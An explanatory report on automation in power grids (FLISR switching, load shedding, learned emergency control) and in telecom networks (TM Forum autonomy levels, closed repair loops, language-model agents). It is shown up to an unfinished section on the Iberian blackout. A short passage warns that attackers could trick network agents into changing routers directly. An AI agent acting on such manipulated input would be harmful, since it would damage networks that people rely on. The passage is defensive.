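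That is a reduction of 95 percent, but Utkarsh and colleagues assumed that the software could control equipment inside homes and reduce each customer's demand by any amount. Few grid operators can do that. On a real feeder, solar panels can also cause the software to underestimate demand. Suppose the last section uses 5 MW and its rooftop panels supply 2 MW, so the feeder's meter shows 3 MW. The panels switch off in the outage and take several minutes to restart. When the tie closes, the neighbouring feeder has to supply the full 5 MW, which would raise its load from 6 to 11 MW and exceed the 10 MW limit.

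#### Crews at work

A line that has no power may have a crew working on it. Control-room operators mark equipment being worked on with electronic safety tags, and the software checks for these tags before it operates a switch. Depending on its settings, Oracle's software either excludes any plan that would operate a tagged device or passes the plan to a person. It can also block a device when a crew is on site. A tag for work on live wires can remove all feeders connected to the tagged device from automatic switching.

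Switching off a breaker's reclosing function also disables FLISR there, according to Oracle. This makes sense because people often turn off reclosing to protect a crew working on the line. If the breaker then trips, the crew may have caused the fault, so the system should not restore power automatically.

All these blocks depend on people entering the tag or the crew's location. The software cannot detect a crew that nobody has recorded.

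#### Missing or contradictory data

The software stops or hands back control when it cannot reliably determine the feeder's state. The reasons listed in Oracle's manual include failed communication with a device, late reports, missing voltage readings, conflicting fault flags, and several faults on the same feeder. Without these checks, a single missing flag could lead to a dangerous plan. If switch 2 on the example feeder failed to report a fault in the last section, the software would place the fault in the middle section and close the tie onto the damaged last section.

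Communication can also fail halfway through a plan. Oracle's software resends a command if a switch does not respond, up to a set number of times. If the step still fails, the software normally abandons the steps that depend on it. The feeder may then be partly switched, with the fault isolated but the last section still without power. The control-room operator has to work out which steps were completed before continuing.

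#### Deliberate power cuts

Load shedding disables fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) across Oracle's whole system. A control-room operator cannot return it to manual or automatic mode until the load-shedding signal ends. Without this block, the software might treat a deliberate outage as a fault and reconnect customers when the grid could not supply them.

#### A wrong grid model

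A central program can only check a plan against its own map of the grid, so if the map shows a thick wire where there is a thin one, the program may approve a plan that overloads the real wire. Alabama Power therefore corrected its data before relying on automatic switching, according to T&D World's *The Life and Impact of FISR and Fault Location at Alabama Power*. The company checked or updated more than 9,375 wires, corrected 1,629 fuse sizes and 443 transformer sizes, and moved 217,306 electricity meters to the right phase, one of the three conductors of a feeder. It also fixed 138 faulty sensors. The work took about 18 months, and the company introduced the software at 60 substations at a time, with a goal of 726.

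Even after the clean-up, the software failed to carry out 17 percent of the plans it found between January and July 2022. Some switches did not operate, some plans would have caused overloads or voltage problems, and some parts of the model were still wrong. If 17 percent of faults on the example feeder needed an hour of manual work and the rest took one minute, the average outage would total about 202,000 customer-minutes instead of 182,000. Most of the benefit would remain, but the company would still need enough people to handle about one fault in six.

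#### Storms

Hurricane Zeta struck Alabama in October 2020 and left about 433,000 of the company's customers without power at its peak. The software carried out 84 plans and restored power to 45,991 customers. About 64 percent of the restored sections kept their power for the rest of the storm.

T&D World reports that this led to a debate about whether to leave automatic switching on during a large storm. It had restored power sooner to thousands of people, though only temporarily for some. But every automatic action changes the grid's configuration, which makes repairs harder to plan. With thousands of broken wires and crews spread across the state, a control-room operator has good reason to want switches to stay as they are. A company could use automatic mode in the first hours and change to manual mode once many crews begin work.

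### Results at utilities

The most widely quoted results come from a US Department of Energy grant programme of the early 2010s, in which five utilities reported on their FLISR projects. Apostolov repeats the main figures, reductions of up to 45 percent in customers interrupted and up to 51 percent in customer-minutes of interruption. These were the best results, not averages. The utilities also had to estimate how long each outage would have lasted without the software, because they could not observe the same fault both with and without it.

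The estimate of how long customers would have waited without automation greatly affects the reported saving. Alabama Power uses the median length of other outages in the same district within four hours of the fault, which accounts for storms and slower rural repairs. But those outages may have ended only when a crew finished a repair, while manual switching might have restored power sooner to customers on a healthy section. On the example feeder, assuming a wait of 120 minutes instead of 60 would roughly double the reported saving.

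Between 2018 and July 2022, Alabama Power's software carried out 1,488 switching plans and restored power to more than 724,000 customers. In 2021, it completed plans with two switching steps an average of 19 seconds after lockout, plans with four steps after 39 seconds and plans with six after 58 seconds. These times are solid evidence because the company could measure them directly, but its estimate of 260 million avoided customer-minutes of outage is less certain. That estimate averages about six hours per restored customer, far longer than most manual switching would take, so long storm outages probably account for much of it.

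The company has also automated the decision on how to restore power when a whole substation loses supply. Control-room operators previously had to telephone the transmission control centre to confirm the loss, then plan the switching themselves. Since June 2021, the software has checked the voltage and current at the substation, ruled out a local fault, and restored customers from neighbouring substations. By July 2022, it had done this 26 times, for more than 37,500 customers.

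Newer figures from other companies show similar benefits, but it is just as uncertain what would have happened without the equipment. Duke Energy Florida credits its self-healing equipment with avoiding about 280,000 extended customer outages in 2025. The equipment serves about 82 percent of the company's more than 2 million customers, so this is roughly one avoided outage for every six customers served. The company's average outage time fell to about 64 minutes per customer, the lowest in over two decades, but it had also strengthened poles and put lines underground, and its announcement does not separate the effects of that work from those of the self-healing equipment.

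T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) reports a study of the financial benefit, sponsored by the Department of Energy. The Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric spent $194 million to install FLISR on about 30 percent of its circuits and avoided an estimated 391 million customer-minutes of interruption, which the study valued at $828.8 million, or about $2.12 a minute. At 50 cents a minute, the benefit would only just cover the cost. The result depends heavily on which customers were on those circuits, because a factory that has to stop production may lose far more than that, while a household asleep at night may lose almost nothing.

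Coverage is still low in some places. In March 2025, 350 FLISR schemes covered about 152,000 of National Grid's New York customers. That was about 9 percent of them, up from 6.4 percent a year earlier, and the company's goal is 60 percent.

### From advice to automatic switching

GE Vernova's *What is Self-Healing Grid Technology?* describes an unnamed utility that uses the company's software and controls about 8,000 MW. The utility first tried FLISR on a small group of feeders in advisory mode, in which the software proposed plans and control-room operators approved them. It then extended FLISR to all of its more than 1,000 feeders in only six months, and the software now switches by itself while people monitor it.

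This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the storms it mentions suggest that it dates from about 2018. GE Vernova does not report how often the control-room operators rejected a plan during the pilot, or how often the software made mistakes afterwards. The six months cover only the extension to all feeders. A company with a poor grid model could take much longer, as Alabama Power did (18 months).

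Huntsville Utilities introduced the software in stages. Its engineers first tested it on a computer model, then connected it to a simulated version of SCADA. In advisory mode, the next stage, the software received live data from the army base's grid and reported what it would have done. It then moved to an isolation mode, in which it could open the switches around a fault but not restore power.

Isolation mode is a useful intermediate step because isolating a fault and restoring power carry different risks. Opening a switch on a line that has already lost power rarely makes things worse, but closing a tie switch puts voltage on wires that someone may be touching and adds load to another feeder. In isolation mode, engineers can check that the software locates faults correctly and that the switches operate as commanded, while a person still decides where to send power. When Smith and colleagues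 described the project, the grid was due to move to fully automatic mode soon, and the company planned a separate system for more than 450 switches at a lower voltage.

Other companies are still installing the equipment. Control-room operators at Toronto Hydro can already isolate a fault and transfer customers with remote-controlled switches. The company is adding more switches and reclosers between 2025 and 2029, and expects them to form the basis of a self-healing grid in 2030 and beyond.

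Deaver, who manages research on distribution grids at EPRI, told T&D World that no standard performance test for FLISR exists. EPRI is developing test cases that would let a utility find weaknesses in the software before connecting it to real switches. The test cases will have to cover feeders with their own solar panels and batteries, because power from inside a feeder greatly complicates both isolation and restoration, according to Deaver.

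## Autonomy levels in telecom networks

Telecom operators share a scale for how much of a job software does without people. It comes from TM Forum, an alliance of telecom operators and technology companies that set up its autonomous networks project in 2019. The scale runs from Level 0, where people do everything except some of the monitoring, to Level 5, where software does everything.

### Five activities and six levels

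TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides a job such as repairing a fault into five activities. Awareness is collecting alarms and measurements. Analysis is working out the cause and the likely effects. Decision is choosing a remedy, and execution is carrying it out. The fifth is intent, the goal the network should meet, such as a minimum download speed. The standards body 3GPP uses the same five activities for mobile networks. According to its text in iTecSpec's *Concepts and background*, handling an intent includes translating the goal into detailed instructions and checking whether the network met it.

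| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | Software | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3, conditional | Software | Software | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
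| 5, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Suppose the software in a base station freezes and phones nearby lose their data connection. At Level 0, an engineer notices the problem, finds the cause, decides to restart the station and types the commands. At Level 1, a script enters some of the commands. At Level 2, the software performs the whole restart and helps with the diagnosis, but people still decide when to restart. At Level 3, the software does all the monitoring and shares the diagnosis and the decision with the engineer. At Level 4, it diagnoses the freeze, chooses the restart and carries it out, while people help set the goal. The software would set its own goals only at Level 5 (Telecoms Tech News, 2026).

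TM Forum also describes Level 2 as closed-loop operation under fixed rules, although in the table people make the decisions at that level. Both descriptions can be true if a fixed rule counts as a decision engineers made in advance. By that reasoning, a protection relay on a power line would rank at about Level 2 even though it needs no approval, because a higher level means that the software has more discretion.

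"Shared" is the vaguest word in the table. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* shows that a similar table in the 3GPP standard leaves the form of collaboration open because it depends on the job. A shared decision at Level 3 could mean that an engineer approves every restart, or that the software restarts some stations alone and leaves the difficult ones to people. The scale does not measure who can stop the software or how quickly.

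### One job in one part of the network

TM Forum awards a level to a scenario, which is one type of work (an "operation flow"), such as fault management, in one part of the network (a "domain"), such as the radio access network. In November 2026, for example, the Malaysian 5G company DNB obtained a Level 4 validation for managing faults in its radio access network, according to TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026). The validation does not cover DNB's core network or other work on the radio network, such as planning new sites.

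The blueprint lists 11 operation flows, including network planning, network changes and complaint handling. It gives six examples of domains: radio access, fixed access, core, IP (the routers), optical transport and cloud. Pairing each flow with each of these domains would give 66 possible scenarios, though some combinations matter little. TM Forum selected 20 for 2025 to 2027. According to Telecoms Tech News, a telecom operator with two validated Level 4 scenarios may still be at Level 2 or 3 overall. TM Forum has a separate model for judging a whole company, described in its *IG1403 Comparing AOMM and Autonomous Network Levels Evaluations v1.2.0*.

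The first validated Level 4 scenario involved saving energy rather than handling faults. The Danish company TDC NET uses Ericsson software to reduce energy use in its radio network. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports that the software cut the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by roughly 5 percent in the part of the network where it ran, and saved an estimated 800 megawatt-hours in 2024. Changing the core network could earn the same level, although a mistake there could disconnect millions of customers, while a mistake in saving energy might slow some phones for a while.

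Even within a scenario, people still do some of the work at Level 4. The blueprint's target for fault management has them visit sites and review high-risk commands. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which assigns all execution to software. In practice, a telecom operator might let software restart one base station but require an engineer to approve a command that could cut off a city.

### NBN Co's repair loop

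In June 2026, NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, obtained a Level 4 validation for software that protects its fixed wireless service from atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. The service covers 800,000 homes and businesses, mostly outside the cities, and connects them by radio from a nearby tower.

Ducting often occurs when warm air lies above cooler air. The boundary traps radio waves near the ground and carries them far beyond their normal range, so distant towers interfere with each other. The effect can be severe on networks where towers and customers take turns transmitting on the same frequency, with a short silent gap between turns. A signal from a tower 100 kilometres away arrives 0.33 milliseconds late (100 ÷ 300,000 seconds). If the gap lasts only 0.2 milliseconds, the late signal drowns out customers who have begun to transmit.

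Ericsson, which supplied the software, lists the steps of the loop (Ericsson, 2026). The numbers and the choice of remedies below are made up to show how such a loop can work.

1. **Intent.** People set a goal, such as at least 25 megabits per second for every customer in the evening. An AI agent translates it into tasks, such as measuring the speed in each area every minute.
2. **Monitoring.** The software sees the speed in one area fall from 50 to 40 megabits per second.
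3. **Prediction.** A model estimates that the speed will reach 20 within half an hour. The service still meets the goal, but it soon will not.
4. **Impact.** The software works out that 300 homes would notice.
5. **Locating the cause.** Heavy use, a damaged link behind the tower or interference could all explain the slowdown. Traffic is normal and the link is healthy, but several towers report more radio noise at the same time, which points to ducting.
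6. **Fix.** The software generates several remedies, such as tilting antennas down, lowering the power of a distant tower or moving customers to another frequency. It estimates the effect of each, chooses one and carries it out.
7. **Rollback.** The software measures the speed again. If it has risen to 35, the new settings stay. If it has fallen to 15, the software restores the old settings or tries a simpler remedy.

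A wrong diagnosis in the fifth step could make things worse. If the software mistook the interference for a weak signal and raised the tower's power, the tower would cause more interference elsewhere.

Rollback works well for settings because the software can store the old values. It cannot undo the poor service customers have already had, and it fails if the new settings cut the connection that carries the commands. Engineers can guard against that failure by making the equipment restore its old settings unless it receives a confirmation within a few minutes. Changing weather also complicates the check. If the duct disappears on its own, a useless remedy will look successful, and if it strengthens, the software may undo a remedy that was helping.

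Mitchell (2026), in *NBN Co wins TM Forum Level 4 for service assurance*, notes that interference of this kind can appear quickly and affect large areas, which makes an automatic response more practical than relying on people alone. Ericsson says the loop makes weather-related slowdowns shorter and less frequent, but gives no figures for the improvement or for how often the software had to roll back a change.

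#### The "standard operational flow"

Ericsson says the loop runs without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", but it does not define that flow or say how many events fall outside it.

A telecom network presumably can't handle a broken antenna autonomously, because someone has to replace the part. It might also need human help when two simultaneous faults produce conflicting symptoms, when no remedy meets the goal set for the network, or when a rollback fails. On power grids, fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) software returns control to operators for similar reasons.

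Telecoms Tech News suggests asking which events count as non-standard, how often they happen and who is on duty when they do. If the software handled 950 of 1,000 events a month, people would still have to handle the other 50, probably including the hardest. As with FLISR, they might also have to take over halfway through a series of changes.

### How a scenario gets its score

#### Self-assessment

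A telecom operator can score its own scenarios with a questionnaire from TM Forum called ANLET (Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool). Staff choose a scenario, break each activity into capabilities, and select the answer that best describes how the network handles each one. The capabilities have different weights. China Mobile (2025) filed this score sheet for managing faults in its core network in Guangdong province, with A as the highest answer:

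| Activity | Capability | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Collecting data and grouping alarms | 10% | A |
| Analysis | Identifying faults | 10% | A |
| Analysis | Predicting risks | 10% | A |
| Analysis | Finding the part of the network at fault | 15% | A |
| Analysis | Finding the exact cause | 15% | A |
| Decision | Generating a remedy | 10% | A |
| Decision | Testing the remedy beforehand | 10% | B |
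| Execution | Carrying out the remedy | 10% | B |
| Execution | Checking the service afterwards | 10% | A |

The sheet gives a result of 3.6. This fits a weighted average in which A is worth 4 points and B is worth 2:

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6

It would also explain NBN Co's score of exactly 4.0, since all eight of its capabilities received an A.

A score of 3.6 is close to Level 4, but the two B answers are for testing a remedy and carrying it out, the steps where a mistake can reach customers and where a person is most likely to want a say. Because the score is an average, strong analysis can make up for weak execution. The individual answers are therefore a better guide to human control than the overall score.

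The result also depends on which faults the assessment covers. China Mobile's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025) lists ten categories of fault that make up about 95 percent of fault tickets (the records that staff or software open for each fault) on Guangdong's IP network. China Mobile puts the share in Henan province at over 90 percent.

An operator can automate most types of fault but only a minority of tickets. One of the blueprint's Level 4 targets is to automate at least 90 percent of the fault types in a scenario. In Guangdong, failures of physical ports (the sockets where cables plug in) make up 59 percent of tickets. Software that handled the other nine fault types would cover 90 percent of the listed types but only about 36 percent of tickets.

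Two dozen telecom operators tried the questionnaires in 2024. The first results were hard to compare, so TM Forum standardised the questions for faults in radio and core networks, and most of the operators repeated the assessment. Companies can still give themselves generous answers to standard questions. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, expected every telecom operator to reach Level 4 by 2025 if they assessed themselves without external review, according to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* puts Asia ahead of other regions with an average of 3.56, but those scores are also self-assessed.

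#### Independent validation

In 2025, TM Forum introduced a validation service to check these scores. A certified evaluator assesses the scenario and submits the result with supporting evidence, and TM Forum has it audited. Evaluators must first complete a course that includes practice with the questionnaire. TM Forum (2025) reported that 13 member companies had taken the course, including IBM, which sells consulting services to telecom operators.

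An audit makes it harder to claim a capability that does not exist, but the auditors work from the same questionnaire, which TM Forum itself found too subjective and too general in a March 2026 study. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports this finding and that improvements are under way. Two careful auditors can accept different answers to a vague question. TM Forum has continued to award validations, with more than 35 in November 2026 according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026).

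Some companies rate their software on the scale without using the questionnaire. T-Mobile, an American mobile operator, uses software called Dynamic CX to prepare its network for crowds at concerts, matches and graduations. In Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026), T-Mobile's network chief, Ankur Kapoor, rates the software at Level 4.5. He would call it Level 5 once its calendar included 99 percent of events, up from about 95 percent. But TM Forum reserves Level 5 for software that handles all scenarios, so a more complete calendar would not qualify software that does only one job.

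### Reported results

A high autonomy level means that systems do more of the work, but it doesn't measure whether repairs are quicker or service is better. The link between autonomy and measurable business results "remains fragile", according to TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*. Most published results come from operators or their suppliers.

#### China Mobile

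China Mobile has the most detailed baseline. In 2023, it handled 30,000 fault tickets a month on the IP links that carry mobile traffic in Guangdong. A ticket typically took 30 to 100 minutes to resolve, and back-office experts spent an average of 45 minutes on each, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*. That is 22,500 hours of expert time a month, or about 140 full-time jobs at 160 hours a month each. Activating one of these links took 54 steps, 41 of them at least partly manual.

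China Mobile and the equipment maker Huawei then built software to handle faults and customer complaints, starting in Guangdong and Zhejiang provinces. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that the software cut average repair time by 30 percent and back-office maintenance labour by more than 30 percent. If the cut in repair time applied evenly to the Guangdong tickets, repairs that took 30 to 100 minutes would take 21 to 70. But the average also includes customer complaints, so the effect on these faults may differ.

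Huawei reports the same cut in repair time but describes the labour result as a 30 percent improvement in maintenance efficiency. If this means each person does 30 percent more work per hour, the hours needed fall by only 23 percent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). Huawei is a partner in the project, so it is not an independent source.

TM Forum also reports in its case study that China Mobile reduced its labour needs by the equivalent of 5,500 people a year, about 10 percent of the workforce in the areas concerned. Three quarters of the reduction was in network operations and the rest in customer operations. The 10 percent figure is consistent with the cut of more than 30 percent in back-office maintenance, which employs only part of this workforce. The case study does not include figures for how many people left and how many moved to other work.

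A newer project deals with faults that cross from one domain to another, such as a broken transport link that sets off alarms at hundreds of base stations. DevTelecoms' *China Mobile’s EVP Li Huidi* (2026) reports that in a provincial trial serving 110 million users, repair time fell by 25 percent and China Mobile saved more than 100 person-years of labour annually. The labour saving is small for a network of that size. Faster repair is probably the main benefit, but the article does not give the original repair time.

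#### Telkomsel

In eastern Indonesia, the mobile operator Telkomsel tested software that predicts network problems. Fierce Network, citing TM Forum's 2026 study, reports that traffic lost to problems fell by 12.6 percent and average repair time by 6 percent, while an index of customer experience rose by 14.7 percent. The Fierce Network report gives no starting values and mentions no comparison area without the software.

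A 6 percent cut would save about seven minutes on a two-hour repair. Lost traffic may have fallen by more because the software prevented some faults or directed repairs to the busiest sites first. Better weather or fewer power cuts during the trial could also explain the larger fall.

#### T-Mobile in a winter storm

Winter Storm Fern struck the United States around 23 January 2026 and left more than 1 million customers without power. T-Mobile's software made about 30,000 antenna changes to keep phones connected, according to Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026). The company's head of field engineering told Fierce Network in a separate interview that the changes took three days. That is about seven changes a minute, too many for engineers to review one by one.

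Most of an antenna's signal normally points slightly downwards, so that each site serves its own area. When a site fails, the software tilts a neighbouring site's antenna up to reach the phones that have lost service. For an antenna 30 metres above flat ground, reducing the downward angle from 6 to 3 degrees moves the centre of the beam from about 285 to 570 metres away. The neighbouring site then serves more phones over a larger area, so each may get a slower connection. When the failed site returns, the software has to rebalance the antennas.

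The software also powered down equipment to save batteries. T-Mobile's *Every Second Counts* credits it with keeping sites running for a combined total of more than 250,000 additional minutes. Of the customers who lost service, 68 percent were back within an hour and 98 percent within eight.

The number of changes is good evidence that the software acted on a large scale. The reconnection figures are weaker evidence of its effect, because T-Mobile does not compare them with those from a similar storm without the software. Restored power, generators and repair crews would also have reconnected customers. The figure for extra minutes depends on an estimate of how long the batteries would otherwise have lasted.

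Like neighbouring controllers on a power grid, T-Mobile's automatic systems can work against each other. One program switches off equipment at quiet times to save energy, and another, Dynamic CX, adds capacity for crowds. If a crowd gathers unexpectedly at midnight, the energy-saving program may shut down equipment that Dynamic CX needs. Kapoor says that T-Mobile added a module that checks actual traffic and lets Dynamic CX override the energy saving.

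### What language models add

Older repair loops follow rules, such as restarting a base station when two particular alarms appear together. Workshop slides published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, say this kind of automation is suitable only when both the process and the result are highly predictable. A rule can fail if a software update changes even the wording of an alarm.

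A language model can read alarms, equipment logs, manuals and engineers' notes together, even when suppliers use different terms for the same fault. An agent is software that uses such a model to plan several steps and call other programs to carry them out. It might query a router, compare the reply with the manual, test a new setting in a simulation and then apply it.

China Mobile's Zhejiang subsidiary and the equipment maker ZTE replaced rule-based alarm handling on the transport network with a system that combines language models, smaller AI models and a digital twin of the network. GSMA's *Faster Troubleshooting for Transport Networks* reports that manual repair often took two to three hours. The new system identifies the cause correctly in more than 90 percent of cases. It could still misdiagnose up to about 100 in every 1,000 faults, so a closed loop needs to test each remedy and check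 the service afterwards.

Language models can also connect systems from different suppliers. China Mobile used a team of agents to manage the network at a conference in Wuzhen, including one that monitored it and another responsible for service quality. GSMA's *End to End Automation of Networks Operations* (2025) quotes a ZTE director who says that agents can cooperate more smoothly in natural language than through custom protocols. But natural language can be ambiguous. If one agent asks another to "reduce the load" on a router, the second could move traffic elsewhere or block some of it, while a strict protocol would require the first agent to name the exact action.

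#### Executing or proposing

TM Forum's blueprint distinguishes copilots, which help a person in a particular role, from agents, which handle a scenario. If a base station froze, a copilot would explain the likely cause and suggest a restart, leaving an engineer to give the command, while an agent would restart the station itself. China Mobile uses both. In the blueprint's design, the agent repairs what it can, and a copilot alerts staff when they need to take over.

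NBN Co's software carries out its own remedies. By contrast, slides by China Telecom show AI that assigns tickets, finds causes, writes repair plans and recommends solutions, so it works in advisory mode for the repair itself. According to Geelen, Deutsche Telekom presents its RAN Guardian Agent, which monitors the mobile network and helps with troubleshooting, as a first step towards a network that repairs itself. A manager at the French operator Orange describes a similar progression in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set limits, and finally coordinates work across domains.

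Even where an agent acts alone, the language model does not have to control every step. China Mobile and Huawei built a telecom model with more than 10 billion parameters to reduce invented answers, and combined it with smaller specialised models. A telecom operator can also restrict the agent to approved commands and have ordinary software reject any setting outside a safe range. A mistaken diagnosis could then lead to an unnecessary restart, but not to an unapproved command.

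TM Forum argues that companies cannot reach Level 4 without agents. TDC NET's energy software is a possible counterexample, because ordinary machine learning can predict when a cell will carry little traffic. Agents are more useful for faults, where the evidence is often text and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

One argument for letting agents execute changes is TM Forum's claim that human error during changes causes the overwhelming majority of network outages. But where people make most of the changes, they will also cause most of the failures. A fair comparison between people and agents would count failures per 1,000 changes of similar difficulty, and TM Forum does not give that figure.

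Agents also give attackers a new way into the network. An attacker who tricks an advisory system can produce a bad recommendation, which an engineer may reject, but one who tricks an agent with permission to change routers can alter the network directly. TM Forum warns that the protocols connecting agents to tools and to one another increase security risks. Pearce (2026) reports in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that the most advanced AI models are exposing new security risks while telecom operators deploy agents.

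## Shutdown and restoration decisions people make in power grids

Control rooms can operate most switches on a transmission grid remotely, so software could carry out almost any shutdown or reconnection. People still decide when to cut off customers on purpose and when to re-energize equipment. Some of these decisions require choosing between groups of customers, and others depend on facts that no sensor measures, such as whether a crew has climbed down from a pylon.

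### Ordered load shedding

When a grid runs short of power, control-room operators start reserve plants, buy imports and ask large customers to use less. If that is not enough, they order load shedding. They may also order it to relieve an overloaded line, as PJM did in the 2022 windstorm.

In North America, NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011, defines three levels of alert:

- **Level 1:** all available plants are in use, and the area may be unable to keep its required reserves.
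- **Level 2:** the area can no longer meet its expected demand. It appeals to the public and calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use.
- **Level 3:** cutting off ordinary customers is imminent or has begun.

A reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area, declares the emergency level and can go straight to level 3. The order to shed load specifies how many megawatts to cut. Each local grid company cuts its share and chooses which feeders to disconnect.

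In the EU, which has no such numbered alerts, a transmission grid operator may cut off demand itself when the grid is in the emergency state, or order distribution grid operators to do it, and they must comply without undue delay. The transmission operator then has 30 days to explain the decision to its regulator.

Emergency orders sent between companies can be misunderstood or go unacknowledged. On 6 September 2022, a dispatcher at the Northern California Power Agency misunderstood an instruction from California ISO, and several cities cut off customers although California ISO had not ordered it. In France, power plants must acknowledge emergency messages sent through a dedicated alert system. RTE's annual safety review, *Bilan sûreté 2024*, counts missed acknowledgements as safety events. These fell sharply in 2024, partly because RTE had trained the producers and partly because it sent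 fewer messages.

#### Rotation

To share the burden, a local company usually cuts off one group of feeders for an hour or so, then restores it and cuts off the next. Software can do this switching once a control-room operator has entered the amount of load to cut. Some feeders supply hospitals or water pumps, and others belong to the automatic scheme described below. NERC requires companies to minimize the overlap between these feeders and the manual plan.

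Suppose a city uses 1,500 megawatts (MW), with 400 MW on critical feeders and 500 MW on feeders with automatic relays. That leaves 600 MW for rotation. If the order is to cut 200 MW, the company can divide the remaining feeders into three groups and turn each off for one hour in three. If the order is to cut 600 MW, all of those feeders have to stay off, so the company can't rotate the outages.

At about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, declared a level 3 energy emergency and ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW at their peak. Some customers had no power for days. That night, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, power plants would have begun disconnecting to avoid damage, so control-room operators had less than five minutes to spare.

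#### Relays that shed load

When a large power plant fails, even five minutes is far too long. Before the governors respond, the frequency falls at roughly this rate:

fall in hertz per second = nominal frequency × shortage ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

The shortage is a fraction of the running plants' capacity. The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which their spinning masses alone could supply full output. With a shortage of 10 percent and a constant of 4 seconds, the frequency of a 50-hertz grid falls by 50 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.625 hertz per second and would reach 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds.

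Relays at substations measure the frequency and automatically disconnect feeders that engineers have chosen in advance. In Spain, they do this in eight steps as the frequency falls from 49.5 to 48 hertz, according to the *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) by CNMC, the Spanish markets regulator. The first two steps disconnect pumps at storage plants, and the other six disconnect ordinary demand.

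Solar panels have made that choice harder. If the customers on a feeder use 5 MW while their panels produce 7 MW, the feeder sends 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it increases the shortage by 2 MW. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel on the Iberian blackout suggested blocking the relay when power flows backwards.

#### Why people still give the order

When a power shortage builds up over hours, control-room operators usually wait as long as they safely can before disconnecting customers. In that time, a neighbouring grid may offer 300 MW, a plant may return to service early, or demand may peak below the forecast, and any of these would spare thousands of customers an outage. An automatic rule based on the forecast could disconnect them unnecessarily.

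The case for leaving all of these decisions to people has weaknesses. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a 2021 study for the US Department of Energy, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues found that control room staff typically judge risk without a tool for doing so. Staff must also stay able to perform some high-impact tasks that are so rare they may never do them in their careers. In a large disturbance, the same person may have to correct a severe frequency error within five minutes and a voltage problem within thirty, while hundreds of alarms arrive. Software that ranked these tasks and prepared a fair rotation of outages would help, even if a person still gave the order.

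### Learned emergency control

Some emergencies develop too fast for people to respond and vary too much for a simple relay to handle. After a short circuit on a hot day, for example, thousands of air-conditioner motors can stall. They keep drawing a large current without turning, which holds the voltage down even after relays have cleared the fault. Cutting some demand lets the voltage recover, but how much to cut, and where, depends on how many motors have stalled.

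Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, trained reinforcement learning software for this job in a project called HADREC. The software reads the voltages in a simulated grid every tenth of a second and chooses how much demand to cut at each of several substations. Its reward has roughly this form:

reward = −a × (voltage below the required recovery curve) − b × (demand cut)

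A high value of a makes the software cut demand early and in large amounts, while a high value of b makes it cut less readily. By setting these two numbers, people still decide how much an outage matters compared with the risk of a collapse. In tests on standard simulated grids, the learned controller restored the voltage while cutting less demand than ordinary undervoltage relays.

No grid operator appears to have announced that it uses such a controller to cut off customers. In 2021, Cassiadoro and colleagues knew of very little machine learning research that had been validated and deployed on a live grid. They also wanted people to be able to take manual control if a tool malfunctioned. A person could stop a controller that acts ten times a second only by switching it off beforehand.

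Proof that a learned controller works is also hard to collect, because the emergencies are rare and a live test would cut off customers. RTE has two conventional automatic devices, installed in the 2010s, to protect western France against low voltage, and neither had to act in 2024. A learned controller could run in advisory mode beside such a device for years before a real emergency occurred.

### Voltage switching in Spain

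Automatic load shedding failed to stop the Iberian blackout of April 2025, and CNMC says it may have pushed the voltage higher. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without delivering energy, and this raises the voltage.

#### What people switched by hand

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's factual findings, distinguishes manual from automatic voltage control. Control-room operators connected and disconnected lines, shunt reactors and capacitors. They also changed transformer taps, which set the ratio between a transformer's two voltages. Generators, large consumers and the converter stations of direct-current links absorbed or produced reactive power automatically.

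But Spanish wind and solar plants automatically kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. If a plant producing 100 MW absorbed 20 units of reactive power, it absorbed only 10 when its output fell to 50 MW. The other 10 units stayed on the grid and pushed the voltage up, which made the problem worse.

People had made several important decisions before the final minute. A power plant in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded from its security studies that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. French and Spanish control-room operators followed an agreed procedure by reconnecting lines, reducing the flow between the two countries and setting the direct-current link to a constant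 power. The swings died down, but the voltage rose.

The operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power generators should have absorbed and what they did absorb, according to pv magazine. Without that view, they could not easily tell how many reactors to connect in reserve.

#### Would automatic switching have helped?

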